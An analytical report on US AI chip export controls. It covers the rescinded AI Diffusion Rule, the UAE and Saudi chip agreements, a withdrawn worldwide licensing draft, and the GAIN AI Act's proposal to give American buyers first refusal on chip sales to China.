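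The caps had the separate purpose of keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how dangerous a large cluster in India or Poland would be, even with a known owner and good security. The Diffusion Rule allowed well-guarded clusters to be quite large. A country with three approved companies could have had nearly a million H100-equivalents in 2027 in addition to its quota. In effect, the quota limited companies that BIS had not examined and gave them a reason to apply for approval.

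Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule in *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025) but suggested changes. It proposed letting Tier 2 countries with strong data center security get more chips through agreements with the United States, lowering the limit on purchases without a license, and giving BIS more money to enforce the controls.

The arithmetic supports the proposal to lower the limit on small orders. The limit applied to each buyer, so thirty buyers in one country could have received 51,000 H100-equivalents in a single year, more than the country's quota for three years. This would have been the obvious route for smugglers who can register companies cheaply. However, a lower limit would have required universities and hospitals to get licenses for fairly modest orders. More money for enforcement would have helped under any version of the rule. BIS expected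 the rule to bring in only 800 more submissions, which seems low for a worldwide requirement.

### The case against it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected that the counting was unworkable, and the text of the rule largely supports this objection. BIS defined the quota as a cap on each country's installed base over three years, but said it would track the quota by adding up the TPP it had licensed "in a given calendar year". If the quota covers all three years, a country gets 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If it applies to each calendar year, the country might get 150,000.

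BIS also could not easily have known the installed base. Chips that broke, moved to another country or changed owners were supposed to drop out of the count, but BIS would have known about these changes only if someone reported them. The twice-yearly chip reports came from validated companies, whose chips did not count toward country quotas, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS would therefore have had its best data on chips outside the quotas. It planned to publish a running total of approved licenses, which would have been easy to keep but would not have measured the installed base.

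The quota was also the same for every country. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would have had one H100-equivalent for every eight people, and India one for every 29,000. There is some logic to this, because a country's size has little to do with how likely its companies are to divert chips. But American diplomats would probably have struggled to defend it to the Indian government.

A second complaint was that the rule alienated partners, as another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned. The rule put only ten of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1, splitting a single market in two. The European Commission argued that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith,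 told a Senate hearing that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Microsoft objected even though it could apply for universal status, which offered a way around the quotas.

The excluded countries' resentment began before BIS had refused a single chip, and a better grouping of countries would have removed some of it. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* lists Iceland, Israel and much of the EU and Eastern Europe among the friendly countries that BIS left out of the top group. Adding them would have done little harm if their export controls were sound, though each addition would have made exclusion more insulting to the rest.

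Nvidia and AMD, which both stood to lose sales, argued that countries facing limits might turn to China for AI technology. In 2025 those countries would have found little to buy there, because Huawei accounted for a tiny share of the world's AI compute. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a government that expects to hit an American cap in 2027 has a reason to help pay for an alternative now, and China has a reason to offer one even at a loss.

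### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a replacement under which the United States would share AI with trusted countries and keep it from adversaries.

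BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In one, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend 910 chips could break American rules, and in another it suggested ways to check for diversion. The United States therefore made the main Chinese alternative riskier to use at the same time as it removed its limits on how many American chips Tier 2 countries could buy.

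The replacement took much longer than the announcement. Mondaq argues that dropping the old rule before replacing it reopened a gap. The control on weights had also discouraged cloud companies from training frontier models for Chinese customers, because handing over the finished model could count as an unlicensed export. Once BIS dropped that control, Mondaq could find no rule against renting compute to those customers, although BIS now takes a different view of what its 2023 rule covered.

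Meanwhile the Diffusion Rule remained in the federal regulations. The 50 percent limit on American companies still appeared on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations, as of its last check for updates on August 26, 2026. The notice *New BIS License Types* lists codes for export filers to use for shipments to universal (C76) and national (C77) validated end users.

The rule still exists, but the government has promised not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, to determine whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a "rule" under the law that lets Congress review new regulations. The uncertainty also spread to older controls. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to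 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes the doubts about the headquarters test to the rollback. BIS settled those doubts only on May 31, 2026.

Commerce drafted another worldwide system in early 2026 but withdrew it in March, as Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports. BIS then planned to rescind the Diffusion Rule by the end of September, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). It did so seven weeks late, in the November 19 rule. That rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for Tier 1 countries and small orders, and the data center validated end user program, according to Holland & Knight.

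Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is an exception that lets private companies outside the restricted countries receive controlled chips to develop, manufacture or store such products. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign-direct product rule for AI chips, so a future administration that wanted country quotas would not have to reinstate it.

### Evidence from a rule that never operated

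The quotas never stopped a shipment, so nobody can measure their effect on where compute is located. The public dashboard that BIS planned to use to track each country's quota lists its last update as January 15, 2025, the day the rule was published. The forecasts on both sides also went untested. No country reached its quota and turned to Huawei, and no audit showed whether BIS's security conditions would have kept a large cluster in a Tier 2 country safe. The administration dropped the rule before compliance began, in response to complaints about its expected effects, so that decision is poor evidence that the rule would have failed.

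Under the Diffusion Rule's default-deny approach, BIS put about 150 countries under the same quota, whether or not it had a particular reason to suspect them. This gave all their governments something to object to at once. In 2026 BIS added license requirements, without quotas, for five countries that it could link to diversion. This approach offends fewer governments, but smugglers can move to another country, which the Diffusion Rule would already have covered.

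## Chips in return for investment, in the Gulf and in a withdrawn worldwide draft

In May 2025, the same week it dropped the country quotas, the Trump administration began making agreements with individual governments instead. President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and announced that Saudi Arabia and the UAE would get very large numbers of American AI chips. Both countries promised large investments in the United States.

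The administration could bargain with the Gulf because the 2023 rule, which was still in force, required a license to send AI chips there. Malaysian buyers needed no license at the time, so Washington had no restriction it could offer to lift. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that officials might therefore impose license requirements on other countries to gain the same leverage. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have imposed them worldwide.

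### The May 2025 agreements

Under the reported terms, the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia AI chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. American companies operating data centers in the UAE would get the rest. The arrangement was to run from 2025 until at least 2027 and possibly 2030, according to TechInformed.

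If the chips were all B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each, the yearly allowance would be:

500,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1.14 million H100-equivalents

The Diffusion Rule's quota for the UAE was 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, though approved companies could have built outside it. G42's share alone would have reached about 680,000 by the end of 2027, more than twice the most that the rule would have allowed an approved Emirati company.

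The centerpiece was a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which Just Security estimated could hold up to 2.5 million B200 chips. The world's largest AI cluster at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips. The first phase of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

Saudi Arabia's smaller deal would give it about one gigawatt of computing power, starting with an order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. The deal was part of a $600 billion agreement with the United States.

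### A dollar in America for a dollar at home

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Later export licenses required the UAE to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it spent on such infrastructure at home, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports.

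Such a condition would require buyers in other countries to find twice as much money, but half of it would buy a stake in an American data center, which may well be profitable. Tom's Hardware therefore overstates the cost when it reckons that the hardware would be twice as expensive for them. The condition is hardest on buyers without much capital. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund can meet it with investments it might have made anyway, whereas a start-up in Kenya or a university in Chile probably can't meet it.

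It is also hard to tell how much of the promised investment is new. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) puts the UAE's commitment at $1.4 trillion over ten years, on top of $1 trillion it had already invested in the United States. Because the UAE had invested so much before the chip deal, it would presumably have kept investing without it.

### How many chips were licensed and delivered

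Approvals came slowly, and American companies got them first. In September 2025 the Commerce Department approved licenses for Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). By October it had also approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for use there by American customers, including Oracle. It did so only after the UAE had made concrete plans for matching investment, a US official said in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

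On November 19, 2025, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department authorized two Gulf companies, G42 and the state-backed Saudi AI company Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The GB300 belongs to the same Nvidia generation as the B200 and is more powerful, so each limit was equal to at least 80,000 H100s. Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

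On May 8, 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the country's first batch of chips had arrived, but did not say how many it contained. Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* had reported in January that G42 was expecting chips from Nvidia, Cerebras and AMD. These chips were for the campus's first 200 megawatts, which as of September 2026 were due to come online by the end of the year.

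Two hundred megawatts can power roughly 65,000 to 100,000 chips. The higher number uses Just Security's figures for the whole campus, which work out at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead. The lower number uses a program Humain announced in October 2026, with about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). At these rates, the UAE's allowance of 500,000 chips a year would need a gigawatt or more of new capacity every year.

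Construction and electricity may limit the UAE more than export licenses do. At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Humain is also far from its target. Its October program is smaller than the approval it received a year earlier, and large deployments are not due until mid-2027.

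### The UAE's list of approved recipients

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's most important buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE out of country groups D:4 (missile concerns) and D:3 (chemical weapons concerns) and into A:5, the group of close partners.

That move alone would have ended the license requirement for most AI chips going to the UAE. BIS chose to keep the requirement for the UAE specifically, and then exempted three kinds of recipient:

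- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, but BIS presumes approval, and the November 2026 rule left this arrangement in place, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days.

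The exemption has no upper limit. Under the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft could have used its universal status to put at most 7 percent of its compute in the UAE. The regulations now let it put any amount there, though the reported 500,000 chips a year may still act as a ceiling. BIS's rules on particular uses and users still apply to companies on the list, so a supplier may need a license to ship to G42 if G42 rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

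G42 and Core42 are on the list only until April 6, 2027, when their authorization expires. To stay approved, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean incorporating in Delaware, which takes about a day, or selling a majority stake to Americans, which would change who controls the UAE's main AI company.

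### G42's assurance scheme

The US government made the November 2025 approval conditional on security. G42 responded with what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of safeguards for its American chips under joint US and Emirati oversight. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company had already put in place measures against diversion and unauthorized remote access.

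Morgan Lewis expects safeguards like these to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the safeguards are, because the July 2026 rule exempts G42 from licensing without listing any security conditions, though BIS had published detailed ones for the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, Just Security asked what information the US government would receive, who would have remote access to the data centers, and what penalties the government could impose for violations. The July 2026 rule leaves those questions largely unanswered.

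### Pax Silica

The State Department has meanwhile been building a group of partner countries called Pax Silica. The United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, VOA reports. Its stated aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The group covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026).

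On November 15, 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine of the participants: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, and resolved to set up working groups. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* relays a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week.

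Signing Pax Silica did not guarantee a country easier access to chips. The day after the ceremony, BIS released its November rule, which introduced a license requirement for five countries, including Singapore. The UAE joined after Singapore but has better terms, which it negotiated directly with Washington. Pax Silica may still help against smuggling, since a buyer's front companies are easier to find when customs officers in several countries are looking for them.

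### A worldwide draft in three sizes

In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered applying its terms for the Gulf worldwide. It sent a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to other agencies in late February, and its contents leaked on March 5. The department confirmed that day that it was discussing how to formalize the approach used in its Middle East agreements.

The draft sorted purchases by size. The table gives those sizes in GB300s, the unit press reports used, and includes a minimum conversion based on the B200's TPP.

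| Nvidia GB300s | H100-equivalents, at least | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 2,300 | A license, with faster review |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | 2,300 to 450,000 | Clearance from Commerce before applying for a license, disclosure of business activities and possibly inspections |
| 200,000 or more, for one company in one country | 450,000 | Security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI infrastructure |

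Accounts differ slightly on what the top band would have required. Tom's Hardware says both investment and assurances were necessary, while *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a document that called for one or the other.

The draft had no country quotas, so a government willing to negotiate could have obtained more chips than under the Diffusion Rule. But the draft would also have applied to the 18 allies that the Diffusion Rule had largely exempted. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Under the draft, putting them all in Britain would have required the British government to negotiate with Washington. Spreading them across several countries might have kept Nscale in the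 middle band, where it would have had to disclose its business and perhaps admit American inspectors.

Fudan University in Shanghai argues that such inspections would have turned data centers in Europe into something like American enclaves. A Chinese institution has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but operators would have faced a real commercial problem, because they would have had to give the US government details about their customers or risk going without chips.

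### Opposition and withdrawal

Much of the opposition on record came from inside Washington. A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", and another administration official called it a very early set of ideas. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said the rule could help keep chips from spreading but objected that its license requirements were too broad. He also worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage in negotiations with allies instead of for security.

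Investors seem to have disliked the draft too, as Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's fell 2 percent on the day it leaked. The Commerce Department insisted that it would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who knew the draft told Reuters that the draft also looked quite burdensome.

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. That explanation fits the White House comments, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

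### The American AI Exports Program

Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program. The program promotes sales but does not license them, and President Trump had ordered its creation in July 2025, well before the draft existed. Despite the timing, it was not a replacement for the draft.

For 90 days from April 1, 2026, the International Trade Administration, which runs the program, invited groups of American companies to propose export packages. A package covers the "full stack" of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Some groups would offer a complete package to any suitable buyer. Others could form around a single opportunity and supply only the parts needed for that deal.

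Fudan sees the program as a way to influence where compute goes by choosing the suppliers. That may be true of the deals the government backs, but companies outside the program can still sell abroad. Selected groups must also still comply with export controls, so they would have to apply for a license to build a data center in a country where BIS requires one.

### Leverage before and after delivery

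China had few AI chips to offer foreign buyers in 2025, though supporters of the Gulf deals and critics of the country quotas both argue that buyers denied American chips would turn to China. Just Security cites projections that Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, would make about 400,000 Ascend AI chips that year, fewer than the UAE's yearly allowance. The Ascends were also less powerful than Nvidia's chips and much in demand in China. The first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved 3,000 chips.

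The United States therefore had strong bargaining power, and it gained something from it. Fudan's account lists the removal of Huawei equipment from the UAE among the conditions. A country that has rebuilt its data centers around Nvidia's hardware and software will find it hard to switch back, which is the best argument for selling to a partner that might otherwise move closer to China over ten years.

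American leverage is greatest before the chips arrive, because afterward the host country physically controls them. Just Security notes that Gulf governments could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. The United States could respond by withholding the next generation of chips, which matters to anyone who wants to stay near the frontier. Licensing each shipment makes withholding them simple. BIS gave up this routine check for most of the chips the UAE is likely to import when it exempted the largest buyers in July 2026, although it can still remove a company from the exempt list.

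### Compute abroad

An unnamed official said in 2025 that the world's most powerful AI training facility in 2029 might be in the UAE. Critics worry both about who would control the facility and that less would be built in the United States. Just Security argues that companies able to expand in the Gulf will push less for faster permits and more electricity at home. It suggests requiring cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

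Dollar-for-dollar investment is a loose version of the same idea. If the UAE spends as much on American AI infrastructure as on its own, at least half of the money goes to the United States. But money is easier to relabel than chips, because investing in a data center that would have been built anyway satisfies the condition without adding any American compute.

The war with Iran showed that Gulf data centers also risk being attacked, and guard patrols and customer checks can't protect chips from a missile. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus project. It will probably become a network of sites around the country, perhaps with air defenses and some buildings underground. G42 said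 that work was progressing as planned.

### Who gets a deal

The worldwide draft would have offended close allies that the country quotas had spared. Separate agreements still rank countries, but they cause less open resentment because nobody has to publish the ranking. Just Security points out that Brazil, India and Mexico lack the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds and would need to offer something else. It also warns that the deals give European governments a reason not to take American chips for granted.

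Separate agreements also leave much to the administration's judgment. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran as part of the reason for its new status, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the easier chip access as a reward. Rewarding military help may be sensible, but such help is little evidence that a data center is secure. Buyers can't plan around such decisions as they can around a published threshold. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, Hancock found that a pressing question for Gulf governments was whether the upheaval would slow Washington's chip approvals.

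American companies face the same uncertainty. Musk reportedly opposed the original UAE deal because he thought it favored OpenAI over his company, xAI. Both companies are now on the list of exempt recipients, but a later administration could rewrite the list.

The administration is not preparing a general rule that would make access more predictable. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026, that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's arrangement to be the template if the United States offers similar treatment to other countries in the Gulf or elsewhere.

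## The GAIN AI Act and first call for American buyers

The Gulf agreements encouraged computing capacity in the United States by asking foreign buyers to invest there. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would instead give American customers the chance to buy AI chips before a seller could ship them to China. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the bill in September 2025. It has not become law, but it is the most direct American attempt so far to route new chips to the domestic market.

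Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision that summer to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. In the bill's first text, published in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the sponsors argue that demand for advanced chips far exceeds supply, that Americans wait many months for them, and that production for China takes up capacity that could serve Americans.

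The bill gave priority to American buyers regardless of where they would install the chips, so a US company could use its priority to buy chips for a site in Ireland.

### What a seller had to certify

Banks and Warren's September text was an amendment to the annual defense bill. Two revised versions followed as separate bills: the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which John Moolenaar introduced on October 31, and the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Banks introduced on November 6. All three required a company seeking a license to sell to a "country of concern" to certify that:

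- American buyers had a right of first refusal, meaning that the seller had publicly offered them the chips and would prefer them to the foreign customer
- it had no backlog of American requests for the same or comparable chips, and could not foresee that the sale would create one or reduce production for Americans
- it was not giving foreign customers better prices or terms than American ones

BIS had to deny any application that lacked the certification. An application that included it still went through the usual review, so BIS could refuse it for other reasons. Denial was the default and the burden of proof was on the seller, because BIS did not have to show that a sale would harm American customers.

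### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 10,000 H20s from Nvidia, and a startup in Texas wants 2,000 of them. The H20's processing performance is below BIS's limits, but the bill still covered it because it included data center chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20 has about 4,000.

Under the November Senate bill, Nvidia publishes a notice offering the chips and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to respond. It doesn't have to name the Shenzhen company or publish the price. The startup can ask for part of the order, and it requests 2,000 chips. It then has another 15 business days to take "material steps" to complete the purchase. BIS would have had to decide what counts as a material step, perhaps a signed contract or a deposit. If the startup uses all the time in both periods, Nvidia waits six weeks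 to learn whether it has 8,000 or 10,000 chips left for the Shenzhen company.

If the startup goes through with it, Nvidia can presumably apply for a license to send the other 8,000 chips to Shenzhen, but only if it has no American backlog. The bill defines a backlog as a documented request, with a quantity, price and delivery time, that the seller has not met or cannot meet within standard lead times. If Nvidia were late in delivering 500 H200s to an American university, that order would probably count, because the H200 belongs to the same generation as the H20 and shares much of its production process. Nvidia then couldn't certify that it has no backlog, and BIS would have to refuse the license for all 8,000 chips.

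The backlog test is much harsher than the right of first refusal because a small overdue order can block the entire sale. The right of first refusal removes only one chip from the foreign order for each chip an American buys.

Nvidia also has to certify that it foresees no backlog in the next 12 months, taking into account what it has told investors. On an earnings call in 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said, "The buzz is, everything is sold out". Nvidia later distinguished between chip sales and cloud rentals, but a remark like that would have been awkward for a company trying to certify that it foresaw no backlog.

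The startup has priority over a buyer in Shenzhen but not over Microsoft. If the startup and Microsoft both want the chips, the bill forbids BIS to choose between them, so Nvidia chooses. The September text had promised to help "small businesses, startups, and universities", and it would have let the startup buy at the price per chip negotiated for the larger order. The November Senate bill dropped that guarantee but still barred Nvidia from offering foreign customers better prices.

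Enforcement would have been difficult because only the seller sees its whole order book. BIS would probably have relied on penalties for false certification and on complaints from American customers, who would have had good reason to complain.

### Which countries the bill covered

Accounts of the bill's reach differ partly because the September text required licenses for many more countries than it required certifications for. The later bills used the same list of countries for both.

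| | September amendment | House bill | November Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| License required for | All countries outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Buyers located in, or with a head office or ultimate parent in, a country of concern | Same as the House bill |
| Certification required for | Countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and countries hosting or planning to host their military or intelligence facilities | The same buyers | The same buyers |
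| Countries of concern | The host countries, as assessed by the Director of National Intelligence | Groups D:5 and E, Macau and Hong Kong | Same as the House bill |
| Minimum notice to American buyers | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | Yes | Yes |

The September text exempted many allies from its license requirement, although Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that Americans would come ahead of buyers in allied countries too. Sales to Indonesia did need a license, but Americans had first refusal on those chips only if Indonesia hosted, or planned to host, a facility of the kind described. None of the three texts contains a further condition mentioned in Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025), that foreign buyers not use the chips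 to compete with American companies outside their home market.

John Neuffer (2025), president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained to congressional leaders that the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 additional countries. He also objected that it covered chips for game consoles, that any American could halt a sale indefinitely by expressing interest, and that regulators might treat the normal time needed to make a chip as a backlog. The later bills met most of these objections. They covered only data center chips, set a deadline for American buyers, and measured backlogs against standard lead times. They also limited the license requirement to about two dozen countries and to companies with owners there.

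### The exemption for trusted companies

The two later bills also made some exports easier. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to any country not on the list without the usual license, provided it kept ownership and control of them once they were running. To qualify, a company needed security measures against diversion and a yearly audit or attestation. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company, and it could not put most of its computing power outside the United States.

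The Diffusion Rule had a similar 50 percent condition, but the GAIN bills left out its 7 percent limit on any one country. Under the bills, a company with one million H100-equivalents could have placed nearly 500,000 in Malaysia, compared with 70,000 with universal status under the Diffusion Rule. For a large cloud company, this exemption might have been worth more than priority over Chinese buyers.

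### Passage, removal and partial revival

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers like to attach other proposals to it. The Senate approved its version, with GAIN included, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9, 2025. The vote is weak evidence that senators supported GAIN itself, because it covered the whole defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that GAIN was part of a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments.

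David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had urged senators to remove the GAIN AI Act. According to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*, the administration argued that giving American buyers first call would burden foreign buyers and could drive them to other suppliers, particularly in China. Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

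The House's defense bill had no equivalent provision, and negotiators left GAIN out of the final version in December 2025. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) attributes the omission to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The separate House bill had four cosponsors and was still in committee in April 2026 (LegisLetter, *H.R. 5885*, 2026).

Parts of GAIN's approach survived. Banks says BIS built the bill's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, and that rule includes a condition on domestic supply. His next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let the Commerce Department license less advanced chips for countries of concern only after certifying to Congress that the exports will not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) summarizes the bill without mentioning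 a right of first refusal. Officials would judge whether supply was sufficient, and an American startup would have no direct claim on a particular shipment.

By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act in the next defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. At a Senate hearing the day before, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his similar proposal, and Huang said he didn't know the details of the GAIN bill.

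### Whether Americans were short of chips

The case for GAIN depends mainly on scarcity. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip sold in China is one that an American buyer can't have. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this argument in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Transformer that since 2022 there had been many more willing customers than Nvidia chips. Any sales to China would therefore have left fewer chips for customers elsewhere, especially in the United States.

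The trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* that there was no chip shortage to solve. He cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that electricity was increasingly the real limit. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company had been short of space or power, not really of chips. Amazon's chief executive also suggested power was the bottleneck, though he thought it might move to chips at some point.

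This is good evidence about Microsoft and Amazon, but it is weak evidence about startups because Nvidia has a strong incentive to look after customers that buy on such a scale. Amazon also makes its own chips. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that AI companies were reluctant to discuss the bill publicly because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". MacKenzie was campaigning for the bill, but if he is right about the companies' fear, buyers were having to wait for chips.

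Advanced chips take months to make, so a long wait doesn't prove a shortage. The policy analyst Paul Triolo suggested that production time might explain the delays, and that strong demand for rented chips did not mean Nvidia was unable to supply new ones. Nvidia also said that selling H20s had no effect on its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund doubted this, because the chips have the same components and come from the same factories. If foundry capacity or memory was limiting production, making fewer H20s would have freed some of it for better chips. Exporting H20s already in stock would have deprived American buyers only if they wanted H20s.

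### Whether foreign buyers would leave

Brookings' main objection is that a Chinese buyer who knows an American can take the chips after weeks of negotiation will offer less for them or won't negotiate at all. Rival chipmakers can also learn of the pending sale from the public notice and exploit the uncertainty.

How much this would have cost Nvidia also depends on how scarce chips are. In a severe shortage, Nvidia loses little when an American takes over the order, and a Chinese buyer with no other supplier may still pay full price. When chips are plentiful, few Americans will use their right, so the direct effect is a few weeks' delay and some paperwork. Nvidia risks more when supply is roughly adequate but a few American orders are late, because it could lose a large sale over a small backlog and have no American customer for the rest of the chips.

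Over several years, it matters more whether the buyers have another supplier. Howell argues that Chinese chipmakers are expanding fast and will soon compete with American companies worldwide. Khawam, writing in March 2026, describes Huawei's Ascend chips as significantly behind Nvidia's in performance and manufacturing scale, which would have left Chinese buyers with few good substitutes in the short term. Sacks worried that developing countries would adopt Huawei's systems, but that concern applies much less to the later bills, because they placed no new license requirement on ordinary buyers in countries such as Indonesia or Kenya.

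Chinese policy, as well as American policy, was pushing Chinese companies toward domestic chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, the Chinese government told companies not to buy the chips. So some of the sales that critics expected Nvidia to lose under GAIN were already at risk.

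## The H200 rule and conditional sales to China

The H20 was an early test of selling AI chips to China on conditions. After Washington relented on its April 2025 license requirement, Huang agreed to give the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Meanwhile, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips.

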